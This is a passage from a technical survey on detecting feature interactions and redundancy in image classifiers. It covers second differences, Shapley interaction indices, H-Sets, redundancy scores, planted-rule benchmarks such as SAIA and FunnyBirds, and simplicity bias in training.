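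Side effects of editing can also create an interaction. Suppose the detector is additive, but the editor leaves faint traces that lower the logit of any edited picture by a. The full picture is unedited, so only the other three versions lose a, and the interaction comes out as 0 + a + a − a = a. An auditor can prevent this by sending the full picture through the editor too, for instance by replacing the wood with similar wood.

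Failed edits make interactions look smaller than they are. If each of two removals succeeds independently with probability p, the measured effect of removing one attribute is on average p times the true effect, but the measured interaction is p² times the true interaction. Alavi found success rates of 14 to 43 percent for edited backgrounds. At those rates, the measured interaction would be only 2 to 18 percent of its true size, and a detector with an AND rule could look additive.

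### Attributes that cannot vary independently

Removing a bench from an image also removes its wooden backrest, so the two attributes cannot be tested in every combination. An auditor can treat such attributes as one, or leave out the impossible combinations and draw no conclusions about interactions that depend on them.

Other combinations are possible but rare. Oh warns that replacing one feature independently of the others can produce unrealistic inputs, which force the model to extrapolate. The alternative is to replace a removed feature with values that are typical given the remaining ones. Enouen and Liu (2025) prefer this approach in *INSTASHAP* because it reflects the statistical structure of the data, but it changes what the interaction means.

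An explanation method can report an interaction between two correlated attributes even when the model only adds them. For example, suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If both are 1, the output is 2. If the method removes x₂ by replacing it with its expected value given x₁, which is 0.8, the output is 1.8. Removing x₁ instead also gives 1.8, and removing both gives 0. The interaction is then 2 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 0 = −1.6. This value comes from redundancy in the data, so an auditor who wants to measure redundancy in the model has to vary the attributes independently.

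### How many photographs

In the worked example, the interaction ranged from 3.6 to 4.4 across the four photographs, with a standard error of about 0.17. The error is this small because the auditor used the same photographs for all four versions, so much of the difference in score between photographs cancels out. If the auditor had used different photographs for each version, with the same spread of scores, the standard error would have been 0.40. Reaching 0.17 would have taken about 22 photographs per version instead of four.

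Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use the same idea when they fill in removed features with random background values, reusing one set of values for all four terms of an interaction. They prove that this lowers the variance if scores vary together more strongly between versions that differ in one feature than between versions that differ in two.

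They also give a worst-case bound. To estimate the mean scores of m conditions to within ε, with probability at least 1 − α, it is enough to have

K ≥ B² / (2ε²) × ln(2m / α)

independent samples per condition, where B is the range of the score. For 32 conditions, probabilities as scores, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, K is 358. An interaction combines four means, so its error could still reach 0.4. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 for the interaction would take about 5,700 samples per condition. Matched photographs usually need far fewer, but they have to be varied enough to represent the class.

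### Second differences and dividends

Once the auditor has the scores, there are several ways to summarise them. Let v(S) be the score of a picture that contains only the attributes in S. The simplest measure for two attributes i and j is the interaction already used for the bench rules, also called the second difference:

v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none).

The interaction between two attributes is +1 for an AND rule, −1 for an OR rule and 0 for a sum, but it can depend on which other attributes are present.

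The Harsanyi dividend extends this to sets of any size. It is the part of a set's score that its smaller subsets do not already account for:

d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S), summed over all subsets S of T.

For a pair, the dividend is the second difference with all other attributes absent. The score of any combination is the sum of the dividends of all its subsets, so a complete list of dividends determines the whole truth table.

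Under the two-of-three rule, a single attribute scores 0, so its dividend is 0. Each pair scores 1, so its dividend is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The full picture also scores 1, and the dividends of the three pairs add up to 3, so the dividend of the triple is 1 − 3 = −2.

### The Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index averages the second difference of a pair over all contexts, much as the Shapley value averages the effect of a single attribute. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, give a general formula, which for a pair among n attributes becomes

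I(ij) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! × [v(S and ij) − v(S and i) − v(S and j) + v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other attributes. With three attributes, the third one is either absent or present, and both cases have weight ½.

For the two-of-three rule, the second difference of wood and beach is +1 without a backrest and −1 with one, so the average is 0.

| Rule over three attributes | Single dividend | Pair dividend | Triple dividend | Pairwise Shapley interaction |
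|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | +1 | +½ |
| OR | +1 | −1 | +1 | −½ |
| Equal sum | +⅓ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any two of three | 0 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

The two-of-three rule therefore has the same pairwise Shapley interactions as an equal sum. It also has the same Shapley values, ⅓ for each attribute, so an auditor who stops at pairs would conclude that the detector is additive. The Shapley interaction of all three attributes is −2, which would show that the detector is not additive.

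The same cancellation occurs with more than three attributes. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) discusses rules that accept an input when at least k of n features are present. For these rules, the pairwise Shapley interaction is 0 for every k from 2 to n − 1. Contexts with k − 2 other attributes present contribute +1, those with k − 1 contribute −1, and the two groups have the same total weight.

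These values are also hard to read as shares of a prediction because, as *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes, they generally don't add up to the total change in score. Under the AND rule in the table, the three Shapley values already add up to 1, and the pairwise interactions add another 1½.

### Scores that avoid the cancellation

Dhamdhere and colleagues propose the Shapley–Taylor index, whose values do add up to the total. For the two-of-three rule, the index gives 0 to each single attribute and ⅓ to each pair, so the rule no longer looks additive. But an AND rule over three attributes gets the same values.

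Archipelago, the method in *How does this interaction affect me?*, squares the second difference before averaging, so opposite signs cannot cancel. To save time, it uses only two contexts, one with all other features present and one with all of them absent. The two-of-three rule gets the maximum score of 1. But squaring removes the sign, so AND and OR rules get equal scores. The method also misses a rule that needs three of five attributes, because its second differences are 0 in both contexts. Its developers exclude interactions that need a particular mix of present and absent features, which they consider unlikely.

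Another solution is to keep the contexts separate. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* reports the pairwise interaction separately for each number of other variables present. For the two-of-three rule, this would give +1 when the third attribute is absent and −1 when it is present. Aghilar and colleagues give each pair two scores, synergy and redundancy, which are the sizes of the largest positive and largest negative second differences in any context. The AND rule over three attributes gets (1, 0), the OR rule (0, 1), the sum (0, 0) and the two-of-three rule (1, 1), so all four are distinct.

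Their scores for single features are less informative. Here, redundancy is the amount by which a feature's effect can fall below its effect in an empty picture. Under both AND and two-of-three, an attribute has no effect in an empty picture and a maximum effect of 1, so both rules get a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 0. The pair scores are therefore the ones to use for finding backups.

Zhang and colleagues fit a model with two kinds of terms to a network's outputs on the 1,024 masked versions of a picture. An AND term contributes its weight if all of its patches are visible, and an OR term does so if at least one is. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) shows that an OR term is an AND term with the visible and masked states swapped. On average, about 10 to 79 of the 2,048 possible terms were large, depending on the network. The 100 largest terms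 reproduced the outputs almost perfectly (R² = 0.997) for image classifiers and other networks.

A short list of terms can predict how a network responds to masking, but the terms need not correspond to separate steps in the network. There are twice as many possible terms as masked versions, so different lists can fit equally well. For example, the two-of-three rule is the sum of the three pairwise AND terms, minus twice the triple AND term. It is also the sum of the three single-attribute terms, minus the triple OR term and the triple AND term.

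### Pixel-level interactions: H-Sets

A photograph has far too many pixels for a factorial test. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use derivatives to find groups of pixels that interact. The method works as follows:

1. A segmentation program divides the picture into regions. In each region, H-Sets starts from the pixel with the highest integrated-gradients score.
2. It computes the second derivatives of the class logit with respect to this pixel and every other pixel. They form one row of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, and each is the equivalent of a second difference for tiny changes. Networks built from straight-line pieces have no useful second derivatives, so H-Sets first smooths their corners.
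3. It adds every pixel whose Hessian entry exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5, and repeats the search from the new pixels. It stops at 2,000 features for general photographs or 3,000 for birds.
4. It repeats this in other regions until it has five sets.
5. For sampled subsets of each set, it moves from a reference picture to the actual one and accumulates the absolute rate at which the logit changes in the direction of the subset. The importance of the set is the total over these subsets.

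Mehrotra and colleagues tested H-Sets on four networks and two sets of photographs, using 1,000 correctly classified pictures. They replaced the most important pixels and measured how much accuracy fell. H-Sets did best in all eight comparisons, beating the next-best method by 0.01 to 0.05. Its scores were 0.26 to 0.38 on general photographs and 0.60 to 0.65 on birds. H-Sets also found a planted patch that a digit classifier had learned to rely on.

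These results show that the network relies on the highlighted pixels. They are weak evidence of how the pixels combine, because removing important pixels lowers accuracy under an additive rule as well. Changing the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 barely affected the scores, which stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 on the network tested.

### Does H-Sets leave room for redundancy?

H-Sets uses a definition of interaction that covers any departure from additivity, whatever its sign, but its threshold accepts only positive Hessian entries. A smooth AND rule, x₁x₂, has a second derivative of +1 and passes. A smooth OR rule, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, has a second derivative of −1 and fails. A pair also fails if the output is saturated, because the second derivative is then 0. Mehrotra and colleagues recognise that saturation can hide interactions, so they don't use the Hessian to measure importance. But a pair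 that fails the threshold is excluded before importance is measured.

The sign of the second derivative also doesn't reliably separate cooperation from redundancy when the inputs are pixels. If one cue is bright and the other is dark, the dark cue's presence means a lower pixel value, which flips the sign. A redundant pair can then pass the threshold, while an AND pair fails. H-Sets may still highlight two redundant cues as separate sets if the pixels within each cue interact positively, but its output would not show that either cue can replace the other.

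The attribution step has a similar limit. Mehrotra and colleagues require superadditivity, meaning two separate sets must be worth at least as much together as the sum of their individual values. An OR rule breaks this condition because wood and a beach each score 1 alone and still score 1 together. A superadditive measure therefore cannot represent each cue as worth as much alone as both are together.

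H-Sets meets the condition regardless of the model, because adding up non-negative amounts over all subsets always gives a joint set at least as much as its parts. When two inputs go from 0 to 1, each input alone gets 0.5, the pair gets 0.71, and the total over these subsets is 1.71, whether the model computes x₁x₂ (AND), x₁ + x₂ capped at 1 (OR) or half of x₁ + x₂ (a sum). The measure therefore cannot distinguish between the three rules.

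### Scoring redundancy directly

A negative interaction can mean either that two attributes can replace each other or that one cancels or switches off the other. In *MultiSHAP*, Wang and Wang (2025) estimate Shapley interactions between image patches and words, and treat negative values as a sign of conflict or redundancy. In one example, a model correctly answered "no" when asked whether both dogs in a picture were white. Negative interactions dominated, and Wang and Wang interpret this as the model suppressing misleading evidence from the white dog.

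Oh found the same ambiguity in models for tabular data. An OR rule with both conditions met and an AND rule with one condition unmet can have the same interaction value, −0.25, and interaction values alone never separated the two cases in Oh's tests. Oh therefore checks whether the other features reproduce at least half of the effect that a feature loses in context. If they do, the feature is redundant, and otherwise it is "gated", or switched off. This check correctly identified about three quarters of each kind.

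Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, propose a score for substitutability, which they call the redundancy gap. For a pair u and v, let g(u), g(v) and g(uv) be the gains from adding one or both to the same context, and let g(max) be the larger of the two single gains. Then

base = max(0, min(g(uv), g(max))), span = |g(uv) − g(max)|,

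redundancy = mean base / (1 + mean span),

where the means run over sampled contexts. The score is high if one feature alone brings a large gain and adding the other changes little. For a single context, it gives these results:

| Case | g(u), g(v), g(uv) | Second difference | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 1 |
| v switches off u | 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| AND: both needed | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 0 |
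| Sum | ½, ½, 1 | 0 | ⅓ |
| Only u matters | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The score separates substitution from cancellation, which the second difference cannot do. But as the last row shows, a pair gets the maximum score when only one attribute matters, even though the other is no backup. Using the smaller of the two single gains in the base would correct this.

Kim and colleagues tested the score on three tasks that mostly combine images and text. In one task, predicting film genres from posters and plot summaries, masking the feature pairs with the highest redundancy scores lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.68 to 0.59. Masking random pairs of important features lowered it to 0.61. This suggests that the score finds pairs that matter, but it is weak evidence that those pairs are redundant. Masking either feature of a redundant pair alone should have little effect, and the test always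 masked both together.

### Cost

The table shows how many times an auditor must run the model for one picture with k attributes. The last row uses four contexts per pair, as Kim and colleagues did.

| Approach | Model runs | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial, all dividends, exact Shapley interactions | 2ᵏ | 32 | 1,024 |
| Removing at most two | 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 | 16 | 56 |
| Archipelago's pairwise scores | k² + k + 2 | 32 | 112 |
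| Sampled Shapley interactions or redundancy gaps | up to 8k(k − 1) | 160 | 720 |

With five attributes, there is no reason to sample, because the full factorial test takes less computation and provides every score in this section. Sampling becomes necessary when the attributes are image patches. Wang and Wang divided each picture into 49 patches, which is too many for exact calculation. With 128 sampled contexts, their method took 70 seconds per example on a laptop.

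Mehrotra and colleagues timed several methods under the same conditions. Integrated gradients took less than 0.3 seconds per picture, Archipelago took 6 to 14 seconds, and H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds.

Masking a patch adds almost no computation to running the model, but replacing wood with steel requires an image generator and a check of the result. A full factorial test of five edited attributes on 100 photographs therefore requires making and checking 3,100 edited pictures.

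## Test models whose rule is known in advance

Nobody knows the full rule behind an ordinary classifier, so nobody can say which attributes an explanation has missed. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes this as the core challenge in validating explanation methods. Researchers who work with natural images rarely know which visual features cause a prediction and which merely accompany it. A factorial test doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only the attributes the auditor thought of.

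Many evaluations instead compare explanations with human expectations. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) illustrates the problem with this approach, using the example of a network meant to recognise baseball bats. People expect a good heat map to highlight the bat. But if the network relies on a hitter and a glove, a correct heat map highlights those, and the evaluation marks it as wrong.

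Alternatively, researchers build or train a model that follows a rule they chose, then check whether an explanation method with no access to the rule recovers it.

### An agent that tests its own conclusions

Li and colleagues did this with the agent that misdescribed their wooden-or-beach bench detector. The agent, SAIA (Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent), runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts images. Given a classifier and a class such as "bench", SAIA looks for attributes that raise or lower the score.

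SAIA lists several hypotheses and writes Python code to test them. The code can retrieve the highest-scoring photographs from a fixed collection, generate new pictures from text, edit existing ones, and summarise what a group of pictures has in common. SAIA revises its hypotheses after each experiment until it settles on a description.

Next, in the self-evaluation, a separate copy of the language model turns the description into 20 prompts for an image generator, ten for pictures that should score high and ten for pictures that should score low. For the description "wooden benches", the first ten would describe wooden benches and the other ten would describe benches made of other materials. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise, it gets the pictures with their scores and begins another round. In one case, SAIA first reported that a detector preferred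 teddy bears in educational settings, but in the self-evaluation the highest scores went to pictures of children interacting with the bear. SAIA can run ten rounds, which cost about $3, but it usually stops after two to four.

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with an earlier agent, MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. MAIA runs the same kind of experiments but does not evaluate its conclusion. In the comparison, both agents had the same tools and language model, so the main difference was SAIA's self-evaluation.

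### 130 detectors with one planted attribute

Each model in the benchmark combines two existing programs. An object detector first looks for the object, such as a bus, and the model returns a low random score if the detector finds none. If the detector finds a bus, an attribute detector checks for the planted attribute, such as the color red. The model returns the object detector's full score if the attribute is present and a reduced score if it is absent. Li and colleagues tested a strong and a weak version of this reliance.

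The 130 models cover 18 types of reliance, including colour, material, background, and the age or gender of people in the picture. Some models, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit, reverse a common association. These were harder for SAIA, perhaps because its language model is biased toward the usual association.

To grade a description, Li and colleagues generated 20 new pictures and counted how often the description correctly predicted a high or low score. SAIA's descriptions improved over successive rounds and ended up more accurate than MAIA's, than the best of ten independent runs of a MAIA-style agent, and than descriptions based only on the highest-scoring photographs. A language model also judged which of two descriptions was closer to the planted rule. When reliance was strong, it chose SAIA's in 59 to 62 percent of comparisons, where 50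 percent means no difference.

The planted rule is only as precise as the attribute detector. If the detector mistakes brown plastic for wood, the model responds to wood or brown plastic, and an agent that discovers this will seem to have made an error.

### Two planted attributes

Li and colleagues built ten more models to test combinations. They chose five pairs of attributes and used each pair in one AND model and one OR model:

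- a red bus, in a city
- a tie worn by a man, in an office
- a wooden bench, on a beach
- a vase with flowers, in a home
- an apron worn by a woman, in a kitchen

The table shows how many of the five models each agent described with both attributes, one or neither.

| Rule | Agent | Both found | One found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | MAIA | 0 | 4 | 1 |
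| OR | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OR | MAIA | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Five models per rule is a very small sample. If we treat them as a random sample of such models, the 95 percent confidence interval for SAIA's success rate is 28 to 99 percent on AND rules and 1 to 72 percent on OR rules. If SAIA's five successes fell at random among the ten models, at least four would fall on AND models about 10 percent of the time. The evidence that SAIA does better than MAIA on AND rules is stronger, since a split of four successes to none in SAIA's favour would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. On OR rules, SAIA's one success against MAIA's none is almost no evidence of which agent is better.

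Li and colleagues suspect that SAIA stops after finding one attribute of an OR rule, but this can explain only one of its four failures, because in the other three it found neither attribute. They also observed that the agent had more trouble isolating the planted attributes in OR models and sometimes reported attributes that merely occur alongside them, as with the park benches in "natural settings".

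SAIA's instructions may add to the difficulty. After each self-evaluation, SAIA must group all high-scoring pictures together and identify their common visual elements. This works well under an AND rule, because every picture with a full score shows both attributes. Under an OR rule, some of these pictures show wood without a beach and others show a beach without wood, so neither attribute is common to all of them. A looser description that roughly fits both kinds, such as "natural settings", can then look better than either correct attribute. SAIA must also write a one-sentence summary, and the two examples in its instructions, a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on a beach, each name a single attribute.

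### How half an answer passes the self-evaluation

Suppose the detector gives benches a score of 1 if they are wooden or on a beach, and 0.1 otherwise, and the agent claims only that it prefers wooden benches. These numbers are invented, but the self-evaluation uses the same number of pictures as SAIA's:

- All ten wooden benches score 1, as predicted.
- Nine of the ten other benches score 0.1, as predicted.
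- The tenth happens to stand on a beach and scores 1, which contradicts the claim.

The claim is right for 19 of 20 pictures. The average score is 1 for the wooden benches and (9 × 0.1 + 1) / 10 = 0.19 for the others, so the gap is 0.81. The complete answer would give a gap of at most 0.9. An agent that stops when the gap is large enough would very likely stop here, although it has missed half the rule.

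The same claim fares much worse if the true rule is AND. With a beach in one of the ten wooden pictures, only that one scores 1, and the other nine contradict the claim. The result depends on how often the generator happens to draw a beach:

| Pictures with a beach in each group of ten | OR: correct predictions | OR: gap | AND: correct predictions | AND: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 of 20 | 0.81 | 11 of 20 | 0.09 |
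| 5 | 15 of 20 | 0.45 | 15 of 20 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 11 of 20 | 0.09 | 19 of 20 | 0.81 |

If an answer names only one of the two attributes and the other is rare in the test pictures, the self-evaluation reveals the error under an AND rule but not under an OR rule. This is consistent with the large improvement over MAIA on AND rules, where MAIA usually stopped after finding one attribute.

The pattern reverses when the missing attribute is common. Li and colleagues noticed that their image generator almost always drew a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie. The incomplete claim "ties in offices" would therefore pass for a detector that requires both a man and an office, because the test images would usually include a man anyway. In a separate test, SAIA still identified a tie detector's reliance on men when nearly every generated person was a man, but it needed more rounds.

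Wrong descriptions can pass in a similar way. If nine of ten generated "traditional park benches" are wooden and nine of ten modern ones are metal, with no beaches in either group, the park-bench description predicts 18 of 20 scores correctly. A high self-evaluation score therefore shows that the description predicts scores on the generator's usual pictures, but the description may still name the wrong attributes.

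### Searching for a second attribute

Li and colleagues propose a hierarchical or tree-structured search that forces the agent to look for further attributes. They don't specify the procedure, but with the bench rules, for example, an agent that had found the wood attribute could split its search into wooden benches and benches of other materials. It would then look within each branch for pictures whose scores differ from the rest.

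Under the OR rule, the search among metal benches would show that those on beaches score high. Under the AND rule, the search among wooden benches would show that those away from beaches score low. The approach would also work for the rule that needs any two of wood, beach and backrest. Among wooden benches, either a beach or a backrest is enough, while metal benches need both. This effectively builds a factorial design one attribute at a time, and the agent could skip branches where the score no longer varies.

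The agent would still have to think of the beach. A search that holds wood fixed only helps if the pictures vary enough in other ways, so the prompts for metal benches should cover many settings instead of the ones the generator usually produces.

Some later methods find several attributes without showing how they combine. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly rewrites an image prompt to raise the score of a class, then returns a ranked list of words from the most successful prompts. For a bench detector, the list might contain both "wooden" and "beach". It would look the same whether the detector needs both attributes or responds to either one alone, so distinguishing these cases requires testing the words separately.

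### Artificial neurons with OR rules

Rott Shaham and colleagues had already included combinations of concepts in their tests of MAIA. They built 85 artificial neurons, small programs that each imitate a single unit inside a vision network. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or musical instruments. A third group responds to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

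Human judges saw the true rule and chose which of two descriptions matched it better. They preferred MAIA's description to one from an older method, MILAN, in 73 percent of comparisons, and to one from human experts in 53 percent. Both figures combine all three kinds of neurons. They are also a poor measure of completeness, because a judge choosing between "trains" and "outdoor scenes" will pick "trains" even if the neuron also responds to instruments. MAIA could therefore do well here and still score zero out of ten on pairs of attributes later.

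### Birds with five parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) trained networks on computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species for *FunnyBirds*, an early benchmark with redundant parts. Each species has its own combination of parts, drawn at random from 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. Because a computer renders the birds, an experimenter can remove any part cleanly.

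Removing a part from a photograph usually creates a picture unlike anything the network saw in training. Hesse and colleagues avoided this by including birds with missing parts in the training set. If a bird's remaining parts fit several species, the researchers labelled the picture with all of those species.

Most birds remain identifiable after losing one part, because only 50 of the 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592 possible combinations of parts are species. If a bird loses its tail, eight other combinations share its remaining four parts, and the chance that none of them is among the other 49 species is about 86 percent. If it loses its eyes instead, the chance is about 96 percent. A network that uses all the available information should therefore often recognise a bird whichever single part is missing, as with benches under the threshold rule.

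This redundancy matters for the scoring. Suppose a species can be identified by its tail and wings alone, and also by its beak and feet alone, and an explanation names only the tail and wings. Three of the benchmark's checks would treat it as follows:

- **Overlap with a sufficient set:** The explanation gets full marks, because the check uses whichever sufficient set fits it best.
- **Keeping only the named parts:** The network still recognises the species, so the explanation passes.
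- **Removing the named parts:** The network can still use the beak and feet, so the explanation fails.

Only the last check reveals the backup. Another check can even penalise an explanation for naming all four parts. It deducts marks for naming unimportant parts, defined as those whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5 percent. In a network that uses the redundancy fully, removing any one of the four could have a smaller effect than that.

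Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Integrated gradients, for example, did well on the check for sufficient sets, scoring 0.89 to 0.92 on three standard networks. Removing the parts it identified changed the prediction in 85 to 92 percent of pictures, so in most cases the remaining parts were not enough to produce the same prediction. It did much worse at ranking parts by the effect of removing each one. It scored 0.59 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect match, and the best score for any method was 0.79.

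They suggest that the methods may be unable to communicate relative importance, or that a heat map may be too simple to describe the network. Redundancy could contribute to both problems. If the remaining parts are enough to identify a bird, removing any single part barely changes the score, and the "true" ranking rests on small differences. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking assumes a model that processes each part individually, which real networks need not do. They kept the assumption because most explanation methods give each feature its own importance score, but this means the benchmark can't show what individual scores leave out, such as reliance on combinations of parts.

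### Trained networks with a verified rule

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar trained small networks to follow a rule chosen in advance and checked that they had learned it. Their pictures contain up to three objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. There are 12 possible combinations. Under the AND rule, the answer is yes only if both boxes are present, whatever the letter. The trained network was almost always right on new pictures of every combination, which is good evidence that it had learned the whole rule and not just part of it.

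They tested ten leading heat-map methods on seven such rules. When the answer depended on a single object, most methods placed more than half of the total importance on that object. The methods did worse on the AND rule and on four conditional rules. Under one conditional rule, for example, the large box decides the answer if the small box is present, and the letter decides it otherwise. With one exception, no method succeeded on all the combinations of objects for any of these five rules.

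The heat maps also failed to show which rule a network followed. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods in the test, highlighted nearly every object in every picture. Sometimes the large box looked most important even though the network's rule ignored it. Results were similar for larger networks and worse when the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar therefore regard performance on such simple pictures as a rough upper limit for performance on realistic ones.

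### Newer planted rules

Recent benchmarks use more complicated rules. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses pictures made of 16 abstract patterns, with three classes and two rules per class. Each rule has two OR clauses and a list of four patterns that must be absent. For example, a rule could require A or B, together with C or D, and none of E, F, G and H. When the last four are absent, this rule has four minimal sufficient sets: {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}. An explanation that names only A and C would be correct for one picture but would miss B and D, which can also support the class. Four of the 16 patterns appear in the pictures but are not used in any rule, so the benchmark can also detect explanations that name irrelevant patterns.

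*Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests models that first identify named concepts and then combine them into a decision. One task is to sort pictures of robots into two invented types, "Glorps" and "Drents", by the shape or presence of their body parts. The researchers know the rule and control which parts occur together, while the model receives only pictures and concept labels. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides datasets and models with controlled behaviour, which researchers can use to find out when particular attribution methods fail.

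The most direct recent comparison of logical rules uses sequences of symbols instead of pictures. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) distinguish a smallest sufficient set of inputs from the set of all inputs that carry relevant information, including any backups. None of the importance methods they analysed captured all the information needed in every scenario. Many also gave irrelevant inputs scores above zero, so a clearly positive score did not prove that an input mattered. Scores for pairs of inputs helped distinguish logical relations.

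Schwenke and Atzmueller also point out that the usual check of a heat map can mislead when inputs are redundant. It removes the highest-scoring inputs first and treats a quick fall in accuracy as a sign that the heat map is right. If the remaining inputs are still sufficient for the model to classify correctly, accuracy stays high even though the removed inputs were relevant. Schwenke and Atzmueller prefer to remove the lowest-scoring inputs first. Even if this removes a redundant input early because the heat map gave it a low score, accuracy should stay high until the last sufficient set loses an input.

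The two-of-three rule is missing from the picture benchmarks of Li and colleagues, of Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, and of *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*. Including it would be useful because removal tests, addition tests and pairwise Shapley interactions all fail on it. Li and colleagues could add it by giving their bench model a third attribute detector.

### From planted rules to real models

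Testing a model with a planted rule can show that a method misses a certain kind of dependence, but not how often trained networks have that kind of dependence. The importance of SAIA's results on OR rules therefore depends on how common such rules are in real classifiers.

The assembled detectors are also simpler than trained networks. They use one or two named attributes, and their score takes only two values. A trained network's score may change gradually with hundreds of overlapping features, some of which have no name. A method that fails on a two-attribute OR rule will probably do no better on a trained network, but passing this test doesn't guarantee that it will work there.

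A network trained on labels that follow a rule may learn something else. To separate this problem from errors in the explanation method, Oh runs each test twice, first on the true function and then on models fitted to noisy data from it. Errors in the first test come from the explanation method. Errors in the second may also come from the fitted model, which can contain interactions that the true function lacks. The check by Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar on all 12 combinations serves the same purpose, but it is only feasible with a few attributes. What networks learn when the training data contain several usable cues is a separate question that needs training experiments.

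Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to two widely used models whose rules nobody knows: CLIP and YOLOv8, which detects road users and other objects. They then compared scores for pictures with and without the attribute SAIA reported, using generated pictures and real photographs.

| Model and class | Reported attribute | Generated: with, without | Real: with, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | classroom | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.25, 0.23 |
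| CLIP, scientist | traditional laboratory | 0.22, 0.16 | 0.21, 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.18, 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | crosswalk | 0.54, 0.33 | 0.49, 0.07 |

All the differences are in the expected direction, though some are small. The real photographs are weaker evidence of cause than edited pictures would be, because photographs with a crosswalk may also differ from those without one in other ways, such as how close the pedestrians are to the camera.

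Li and colleagues report no test for a second attribute in either model. YOLOv8 might recognise pedestrians equally well by a crosswalk or by a pavement, or it might need both a crosswalk and a certain viewing angle. The comparison in the table would be much the same in either case. An auditor would have to vary the second attribute both with and without a crosswalk to tell the two cases apart.

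## Networks trained with several usable cues

Training data usually contain more than one cue that predicts the label. A network can reach high accuracy by using just one cue, by adding several together, or by switching to one cue when another is missing. All of these solutions fit the labels as long as the cues agree, so which one the network learns depends on the training process and on how the cues differ. Researchers study this by planting cues in the training data and testing which ones the network learned.

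### Evidence for a single decisive cue

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found the clearest cases of networks that use one cue and ignore the rest. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. To measure it, they built examples from 50 numbers, each enough on its own to tell two classes apart. The first number was a simple cue. It lay between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single cut-off separated them. The other 49 were "slab" cues. Along each, the two classes alternated across five separate regions, so a classifier needed four cut-offs.

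Another dataset places a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always appears above a car and a one above a truck. Either half of the picture identifies the class, but the digit is the simpler cue.

The randomisation test shows which cues a trained network uses. It replaces a cue's value with the value from a randomly chosen example and leaves everything else unchanged, so the cue keeps its usual range of values but no longer predicts the label. Shah and colleagues measured the AUC after randomising cues in this way. The AUC shows how well the network's scores separate the classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It fell to 0.5 when they randomised the simple cue. It stayed at 1.0, and the logits barely changed, when they randomised all the complex cues together. They got the same result with 249 complex cues and one simple one.

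Four standard image networks trained on the joined pictures relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4 percent accuracy on the vehicles alone. In the slab data, networks also learned the complex cues perfectly when the simple one was absent from the training set. The networks could therefore learn the more complex cues but didn't when a simpler one was available.

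Randomising all the complex cues at once prevents them from substituting for each other, which avoids a weakness of removal tests. The test could still miss cues that the network uses only as a fallback. A randomised simple cue always indicates one class or the other, so the test never shows what the network would do if that cue indicated neither class.

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple cue uninformative in 10 percent of the examples, which limited a network that used only this cue to 95 percent accuracy. The complex cues, now with seven regions each, still predicted every label. A network that used them as a fallback would have exceeded 95 percent, but test accuracy was 94 to 95 percent. Training accuracy was 98 to nearly 100 percent, which suggests that the networks memorised most of the examples with an uninformative simple cue instead of learning the complex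 cues. Searching over learning rates and other training settings didn't change this.

### What the single-cue result depends on

Shah and colleagues proved a version of their result for a network with one hidden layer. The data contain one simple cue, one slab cue with three regions, and noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the simple cue are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab cue, where d is the number of input dimensions. The slab weights barely change from their random starting values. This holds even if the simple cue separates the classes by a much narrower gap than the slab cue.

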